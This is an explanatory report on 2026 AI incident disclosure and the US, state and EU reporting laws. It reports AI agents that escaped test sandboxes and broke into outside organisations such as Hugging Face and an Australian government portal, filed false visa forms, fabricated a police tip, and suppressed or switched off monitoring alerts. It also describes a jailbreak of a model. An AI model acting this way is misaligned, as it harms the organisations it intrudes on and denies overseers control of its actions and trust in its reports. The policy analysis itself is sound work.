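Once they knew of an incident, developers took between a day and a month to tell the affected party. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to tell those affected by its intrusions. These were among the most serious cases. In one, Claude had taken passwords or similar credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The owner needed to know quickly because stolen credentials work until someone changes them.

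OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, because the agent had also tried other Australian government sites and a false alarm to a foreign government would have been embarrassing.

But the agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. By 14 September, four days after OpenAI's email, Services Australia was working to fix it. OpenAI may have needed part of August to work out what its agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning naming the portal and the date before it finished investigating.

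Anthropic has been less specific about the nine days between finding the police tip and reporting it. It told the police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October, and published its report on 9 October. These dates suggest that Anthropic prepared one report on several cases and notified those affected just before publishing it, though it may have had other reasons for the timing.

The nine-day wait did little harm in Philadelphia because the tip never reached a detective. It would have done much more harm if officers had spent that time looking for a man Claude had made up.

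The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, which is closer to three months. Anthropic said that this incident and the others in its October report "had minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the outcome, but the outcome was due to a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

Hugging Face made no such complaint. In the announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Hugging Face had learned of the link within a day of OpenAI finding it, and had already contained the attack by then. It also had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which was giving it special access to its models for security work.

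### Whom to tell

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia's mailbox for public reports of security flaws at 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September. The cybersecurity team found it during a daily sweep on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The team began checking the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September.

That Tuesday the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email.

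Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about both the delay and the mailbox OpenAI had used. In OpenAI's defence, the agency provides that address for reports of security flaws, and an outside researcher who had noticed the flaw would have been right to use it. OpenAI's email also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

OpenAI, however, was reporting a break-in by its own agent. Its email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had "identified", as a researcher reporting a flaw would, so Services Australia first checked whether the flaw was real. Senior officials would probably have heard sooner if OpenAI had phoned the Signals Directorate or begun the email by saying that its agent had entered a government server in June. But most of those nine days passed after Services Australia had opened the email, so OpenAI can't be blamed for all of them.

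Smaller organisations can be hard to reach. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to contact the third organisation its models had entered. The Mitiga executive advises companies to make themselves easy for AI developers to find, and to write notification terms into contracts with any firm that supplies them with agents. Such terms would not have helped the organisations Claude entered, because they were not taking part in the tests.

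Of the five dates, the date on which developers told government is the worst documented. Google said it had notified the authorities and Anthropic said it had notified the White House, but neither date is public. Developers also had to decide which part of government to tell. Until Anthropic's October report led a White House task force to demand immediate disclosure of such incidents, a developer could reasonably have been unsure which office to notify.

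### Legal caution and the decision to publish

No developer has said that its lawyers held up a notice, though they had reasons to be careful. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what a company's engineers knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. Australia's government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. In November several campaign groups sued five AI companies in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the Medicare and Philadelphia cases as evidence that the companies can't control their models.

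Involving lawyers doesn't have to delay the first notice to those affected. OpenAI hired outside counsel and technical experts to assist them in the Hugging Face investigation, and it still reached Hugging Face within a day of the alert. Legal caution more plausibly affects whether a company publishes anything, and what it publishes.

Google chose not to disclose Gemini's breaches and revealed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google said the breaches didn't warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. The company compared the episode to a bug bounty. Critics replied that an AI model breaking into real companies was a serious failure of containment, whatever it did next.

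The bug bounty comparison is weak, because companies that run bounties invite people to test them, and these three had not. Google's other point is stronger, because publication would have done little more for the three companies if they heard promptly. But it could still have helped other developers check their own tests, as OpenAI's announcement had helped Anthropic.

Meta also confirmed its case only after The Information reported it. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the confirmation to 5 August and attributes the breach to a configuration error. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter asking exactly when it had detected the breach and when it had told the other company. Meta was still investigating at that point and promised more information once it had finished, according to SiliconANGLE.

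Publication can also wait on the affected party. The Australian government announced the Medicare breach two weeks after OpenAI's email, and the tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI might go public before they were ready. AISI took a week to publish. It spent part of that time working with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted.

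### Cases missing from the tables

Hugging Face detected the break-in to its own systems, but developers or testers appear to have discovered the other cases in the tables. Outsiders found several more. *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026) is a running list. In September, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. Some of these researchers had just discovered agents exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis.

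The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents. The edits appear to have begun on 12 May, almost five months before the foundation announced them. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

Nobody knows how many cases remain undisclosed. The Mitiga executive counts about 30 that the four big developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The executive puts the real total at probably more than 80, but this is a personal tally and Mitiga sells security services, so it is best treated as a rough guess.

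The tables can't show which developer is quickest or most careful. A company that searches 141,006 test runs will find more old incidents, and so report longer lags, than one that doesn't search. The tables also probably understate the lags, because they cover only incidents that somebody has already found. If a developer discovers next spring that an agent broke into a company this October, that lag will be longer than any in the tables.

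Evidence may also disappear before anyone looks for it. The Mitiga executive notes that many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days. Services Australia heard about the June breach on day 83, while the State Department heard about the May visa application after at least 130 days.

Nearly all of these incidents happened in tests, where developers tend to keep the full record of what an agent did. Records of what customers' agents did may be much less complete, since cloud providers may delete the conversations after 30 days.

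## Reporting duties in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law requiring developers to report serious AI incidents. State officials said the break-in didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York and Illinois have passed laws that are based on the same definitions and take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules are broader, and OpenAI told EU authorities about the break-in, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

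### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

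Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. There are four kinds:

1. Somebody gains access to the model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
2. Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
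3. The developer loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

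Only the fourth kind of incident can happen without anyone being harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, SB 53 would require Anthropic to report the theft only if someone was later hurt because of it.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of OES.

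The 24-hour rule applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent takes over the controls of a chemical plant and nobody has been hurt yet. Unless the agent deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes, the event doesn't yet qualify, so the 24-hour period doesn't start. A sensible developer would still call the plant and the police, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to.

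A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes the main deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted text counts from the incident's discovery, so the deadline never begins for a developer that never searches its logs. The difference is big because developers took a long time to find the break-ins of 2026. None of the 72 days that Anthropic took to discover the false police tip would have counted toward the deadline.

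Reports are short and give the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report these incidents through the confidential portal that developers use, which is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

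Large developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Nearly all the break-ins of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, so these summaries are where OES is most likely to read about that kind of danger. But the summaries cover risks that a developer thinks are possible, and don't have to list past incidents.

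Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from public records requests. OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not require anyone to notify an organisation harmed by a model, so a developer could comply with the law without telling the owner of a server that its model had hacked it.

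A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act if they don't.

### SB 53's first year

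There is no official count of reports yet. OES has to publish anonymised figures every year, beginning in 2027.

Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and in return disclose enough for officials to check those practices. The study describes the law as a critical first step that has already influenced New York and Illinois, but concludes that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and OES, so they know the system well but have stakes in it.

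California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the case suggests how much the reporting duty may be missing. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI reported any of them under SB 53. Officials thought that even the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify for reporting, so probably few of the others would have.

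Bonta is suing OpenAI under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The unfair competition law carries penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

OpenAI had asked for a stricter SB 53 in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would address the discovery problem, because developers would have to look for such incidents. But OpenAI was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and its proposal describes that kind of incident while leaving out most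 other ways an agent might go wrong.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to add loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of the order's ideas came from SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required reports when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack might well have met that test. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the governor should have accepted SB 1047.

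The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting and state power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the reporting deadline would shrink from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign or veto most of them.

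The wider definition matters much more than the shorter deadline. A 48-hour deadline changes nothing for an incident that nobody has to report.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of identifying it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

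Unlike OES, the department also has broad power to make rules. It could specify what a report must contain and what evidence a developer must keep. It probably couldn't remove the requirement that somebody be hurt by rule, because the act itself contains that requirement.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The version legislators passed in May gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*.

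Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state does. This could help with reporting, because an auditor who finds an unreported incident in a developer's records can ask why it wasn't reported. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules on audits and safety frameworks take effect later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says many of the substantive duties begin in 2028.

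California and New York both allow federal reporting standards to replace their own. In New York, the new office decides which federal standards are acceptable, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In California, OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's, even if it doesn't require reporting to California. Developers can then choose to follow the designated standard, but a developer that chooses it and fails to meet it breaks California law. OES could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it.

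### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires reports about general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must tell the AI Office, part of the European Commission, about serious incidents "without undue delay", and national authorities where appropriate, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

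- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition also requires harm, but a serious injury to one person or a breach of someone's rights is enough. It applies whether the model acted alone or a criminal was using it.

The act doesn't set a number of days. The code of practice for general-purpose AI does, for companies that sign it:

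- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Unlike SB 53, the code requires companies to report stolen weights even if no one was injured.

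Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it reports without undue delay, as the act requires. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

The duty has applied since August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

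The four systems compare as follows.

| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | One of the four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority | $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 2026 |
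| New York | Closely follows California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Closely follows California | 72 hours | State authorities | The act largely follows the other two states' laws | January 2027, some duties later |
| European Union | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforced since August 2026 |

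### Three events measured against the definitions

The table applies these definitions to three events from 2026: Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, the 20 visa applications that one of Anthropic's models filed, and the break-in at Hugging Face. The New York and Illinois laws weren't in force for any of these events, but the table includes these laws as if they had been. It also assumes the models were big enough for the state laws to apply.

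| Event | Who might have to report | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's jailbreak | Anthropic, not Amazon | No | No | No |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | No, according to officials; if it had qualified, by 4 August | Probably no; if it had qualified, by 23 July | Probably yes, by 25 July under the code |

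California's SB 53 did not require Amazon or Anthropic to report Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon had no duty because the law makes a developer report incidents involving "its frontier models", and Fable 5 was Anthropic's. Anthropic had no duty because three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident require harm, and nobody had been harmed. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, but Fable 5 did what Amazon's researchers asked after they got around its safeguards.

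Amazon could have reported the jailbreak to OES through the channel open to the public. It would have had to explain on the form why the jailbreak was a critical safety incident, and it would have had no good explanation.

Under SB 53, a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic has argued that weaker AI models could find the same flaws, which lowers a jailbreak's score to zero on the company's own severity scale. If a jailbreak led to a disaster, that argument would be irrelevant under SB 53, because the weaker models are foundation models too.

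In the EU, a jailbreak that has caused no harm isn't a serious incident. But companies that sign the code also give the AI Office a safety report on each model, and must update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A universal jailbreak would probably require an update, though Amazon's narrower one probably wouldn't if Anthropic was right about it.

The visa applications don't meet the state definitions because of the words "death or bodily injury" and the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. Hoefer reports that the State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. The fourth definition covers deception "against the frontier developer", but the model submitted the false forms to the State Department, and there is no sign that it was trying to mislead Anthropic. The EU definition doesn't apply either,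 because twenty discarded forms are not a "serious and irreversible" disruption.

**The Hugging Face break-in** comes much closer to qualifying. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and escape from the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the definition also requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion of damage. According to Xinhua, the agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no other customer-facing material affected. The third definition covers loss of control, but again only if it causes "death or bodily injury".

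That leaves deception. The agents exploited a security flaw to bypass the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. That subverts a control, but it isn't obviously a "deceptive technique". The exception for tests might not have helped OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to bring out "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking. So the case depends on what the agents did to hide their activity from OpenAI, and on whether it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Officials evidently weren't persuaded, but neither question has an obvious answer.

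A later discovery at OpenAI seems to fit the fourth definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the complaint quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that hides its alerts from the people supervising it is arguably deceiving them. If this behavior had also shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell OES. The public would not know whether it did, because the reports are confidential.

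Whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the EU depends on which text one reads. The code specifically mentions cyberattacks, and OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so the deadline was 25 July. The act's definition doesn't mention cyberattacks, so a regulator would have to call the intrusion serious harm to property, or show that the datasets contained personal information and that the agents' access breached EU privacy law. The act also may not cover one of the two models in the test, because it regulates models that companies put on the EU market and CBS News reports that this one was unreleased. OpenAI notified the EU anyway. The regulator couldn't yet impose fines in July but was about to gain that power, so OpenAI may have preferred to be cautious.

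The proposals for changing SB 53 would cover different events. OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not the visa applications, because filling in a visa form doesn't involve getting past any security. Newsom's "loss-of-control incidents" could cover both, depending on the drafting. GovAI wants mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover both and many smaller events. None of these proposals clearly covers Amazon's finding, since nobody had lost control of Fable 5. A cloud provider that finds a dangerous jailbreak in someone else's model would still have no duty to report it under any of them.

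### The computing threshold

All of this assumes that the models count as frontier models under state law, and many may not. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them were among the most capable models in the world at the time. Kaplan's explanation is that better training methods have recently improved models more than extra computing power has.

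Under SB 53, a model's computing total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model and then 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the finished model is a frontier model. A second version made from the same base with only 2 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training would total 9 × 10²⁵ and wouldn't be covered.

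Two products that customers consider closely related can therefore have different legal status, and Kaplan's figures are conclusive only if they include all the later training. If they cover only the first run, some of those Claude models may be over the threshold.

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. The computing used to train the larger model probably doesn't count toward the small model's total, because the small model has its own original training run and nothing in the definition adds the larger model's. The total probably also excludes the computing used to run a model after training, although a model usually performs better when it uses more computing to produce an answer.

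A company is a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and "most" implies that Anthropic has. Anthropic therefore has to publish a safety framework, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect the law's employee protections. But the duty to report incidents covers only models above the threshold, because all four definitions of a critical safety incident refer to "a frontier model". If a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, helped someone make a weapon that killed 60 people, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report the incident.

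Under the law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving smaller models. The police would very likely learn of a disaster on that scale without a report. The gap matters more for the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, because if nobody is hurt, the developer may be the only one who knows.

A model can also pass the threshold without anyone having to report on it, because a company is a frontier developer only if its own computing reaches 10²⁶ operations. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another uses 2 × 10²⁵ to adapt it. The adapted model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but neither company used enough to be covered for it.

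Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so people trying to work out which models SB 53 covers have probably included some that it doesn't. A cloud provider could calculate an upper limit on the computing used from its billing records, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

The EU is less exposed to this problem. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the EU threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ is well above it. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk for other reasons. It says that autonomy and the ability to use tools can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

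California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the threshold. The legislature would have to make the change. SB 53 requires the department to favour definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. The first condition counts against a threshold based on what a model can do, because nobody knows that until after training. Computing power is now hard for outsiders to verify, which counts against basing the threshold on it too.

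Lowering the threshold to the EU's level would cover many more models, but training methods will keep improving and the state would soon have to lower it again. It would be simpler to leave the threshold where it is and require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. SB 53 already encourages them to do this, and its employee protections apply to risks from a developer's smaller models. The change would add few reports, because incidents would still have to be just as severe. New York and Illinois could do the same, since they copied the definitions.

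That would still leave out dangerous models from small companies or with no identifiable developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's rules, describes a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could run a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. The models ran on local machines, so their developers would have had no logs of what the worm did. The first useful report of such a worm would probably come from someone whose computer it had infected. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting that doesn't depend on developers.

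## How the US federal government receives reports

When Amazon's chief executive raised a jailbreak with the White House in June 2026, no federal office was responsible for receiving such findings. Officials have since assembled parts of a reporting channel, mostly from pledges, statements and voluntary guidance. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has broken out and hacked somebody.

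### From the June order to the October warning

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm the ones they found and get patches to users. If a model found a flaw in the software that controls hospital pumps, for example, the clearinghouse could confirm it and help get the patch to hospitals.

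A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI model itself, so it doesn't obviously belong in the clearinghouse. Still, the clearinghouse may be another reason officials sent Andy Jassy to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Trump had given Bessent the task nine days earlier.

Trump also told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could use it to ask whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. That part of the order doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that companies didn't have to share information about their latest models.

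The White House presented the finished framework to selected companies in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework contained no process for reporting incidents publicly, and nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph it. The companies have had to rely largely on memory, which makes it harder to tell whether an incident needs reporting. Anthropic had made its own reporting commitments on 30 June, when the government lifted its export controls, but these did not give other companies anywhere to send reports.

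In late September, Trump and AI executives agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's official term for AI. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, the accord's principles are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that the companies promised internal controls and teams to track what their models can do, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee those teams. These measures might uncover an unreported incident, but they don't commit the companies to telling the government about it.

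Fischer and Presta list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and xAI. The list does not include Amazon or Microsoft, which both sell access to other companies' models.

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October. Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed that an AI model had sent false visa applications and a false police tip, the task force said that notifying people and repairing harm was "not optional" but a critical national security duty. It also demanded full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement but named no penalties, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

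A task force's announcement can't create a legal duty. But developers had seen in June how quickly the administration could take a model off the market, so few would have felt free to ignore the warning.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, the job of building a reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A finding like Amazon's would fit that list. Who would receive the reports hasn't been publicly settled. If the Pentagon did, some companies would be reporting their failures to one of their own customers.

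The task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. Two days later its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used the visa case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, a period that ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from its first meeting.

### What is binding in December 2026

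Some companies do have federal duties to report cybersecurity incidents. Mondaq's *The Shifting Nature Of Cyber Incident Regulatory Reporting Obligations* describes the two duties in the last rows of this table, as they stood in 2025.

| Measure | What companies should do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Offer models for testing before release; join the clearinghouse | Voluntary for companies |
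| White House accord, September | Set up internal teams, outside auditors and an independent committee | Pledge by the signatories |
| Task force statement, 9 October | Report incidents immediately and repair the harm | None of its own |
| Michael's reporting system | Warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Still in development |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, 16 October | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | Voluntary |
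| Securities rule | Disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material | Binding on public companies |
| Defence contracting rule | Report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovery | Binding on contractors it covers |

Regulators wrote the securities and defence rules mainly for companies that had been attacked, rather than for developers whose agents break into somebody else's server. Anthropic became a public company in November, so the securities rule now applies to it, but 20 discarded visa applications would hardly be material to its investors.

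The accord's signatories have said they will have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of December. They want the independent committee that will judge whether they kept their promises to meet by 31 January 2027. Michael told the task force on 12 November that he was making progress on national reporting standards, CNA reports. At the end of November, according to Fischer and Presta, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

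### What counts as a control incident

The most detailed federal guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published the day after the task force's first meeting. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Three of its ten practices are about reporting.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise a policy, control or security measure the operator imposed to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. These limits can be implicit, and the action doesn't have to affect anybody outside the company. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

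The visa applications show how much wider this is than the state laws, none of which would cover them. The model submitted the real form after its practice copy failed to load. A practice exercise implies that the model should stay off the State Department's website, even if nobody told it so. The agencies also give unauthorised contact with outside parties as an example of a control incident. It remains unclear whether the applications were "significant", because the agencies don't define that word and list severity scores as future work.

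If a network filter had stopped the model on its way to the real form, that would probably have been a near miss.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. The agencies therefore exclude prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. They also exclude intentional backdoors, such as training that makes a model misbehave when it encounters a secret cue.

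The definition doesn't mention jailbreaks, but the same reasoning excludes them. Someone who jailbreaks a model is telling it what to do, either as its operator or as an attacker. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to find security flaws, and it found them, so their result was neither a control incident nor a near miss. It would have counted as one or the other if Fable 5 had gone on to attack a server the researchers hadn't mentioned.

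The exclusion makes sense because an ordinary cybersecurity incident involves somebody attacking a computer system, while in a control incident the AI system itself causes the problem. Security teams already have procedures for tracing attackers, but an agent that exceeds its instructions on its own raises a question about how its developer trained and supervised it.

But the distinction is hard to apply on the first day. A company that finds an unknown agent on its server can't tell whether somebody hijacked the agent, and the developer may need days to find out from the logs. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot. Developers could avoid most of the problem by sending the first notice before deciding what kind of incident it was.

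### Who should hear about it

The reporting practices, as National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarise them, come to this:

| Recipient | What the company should provide |
|---|---|
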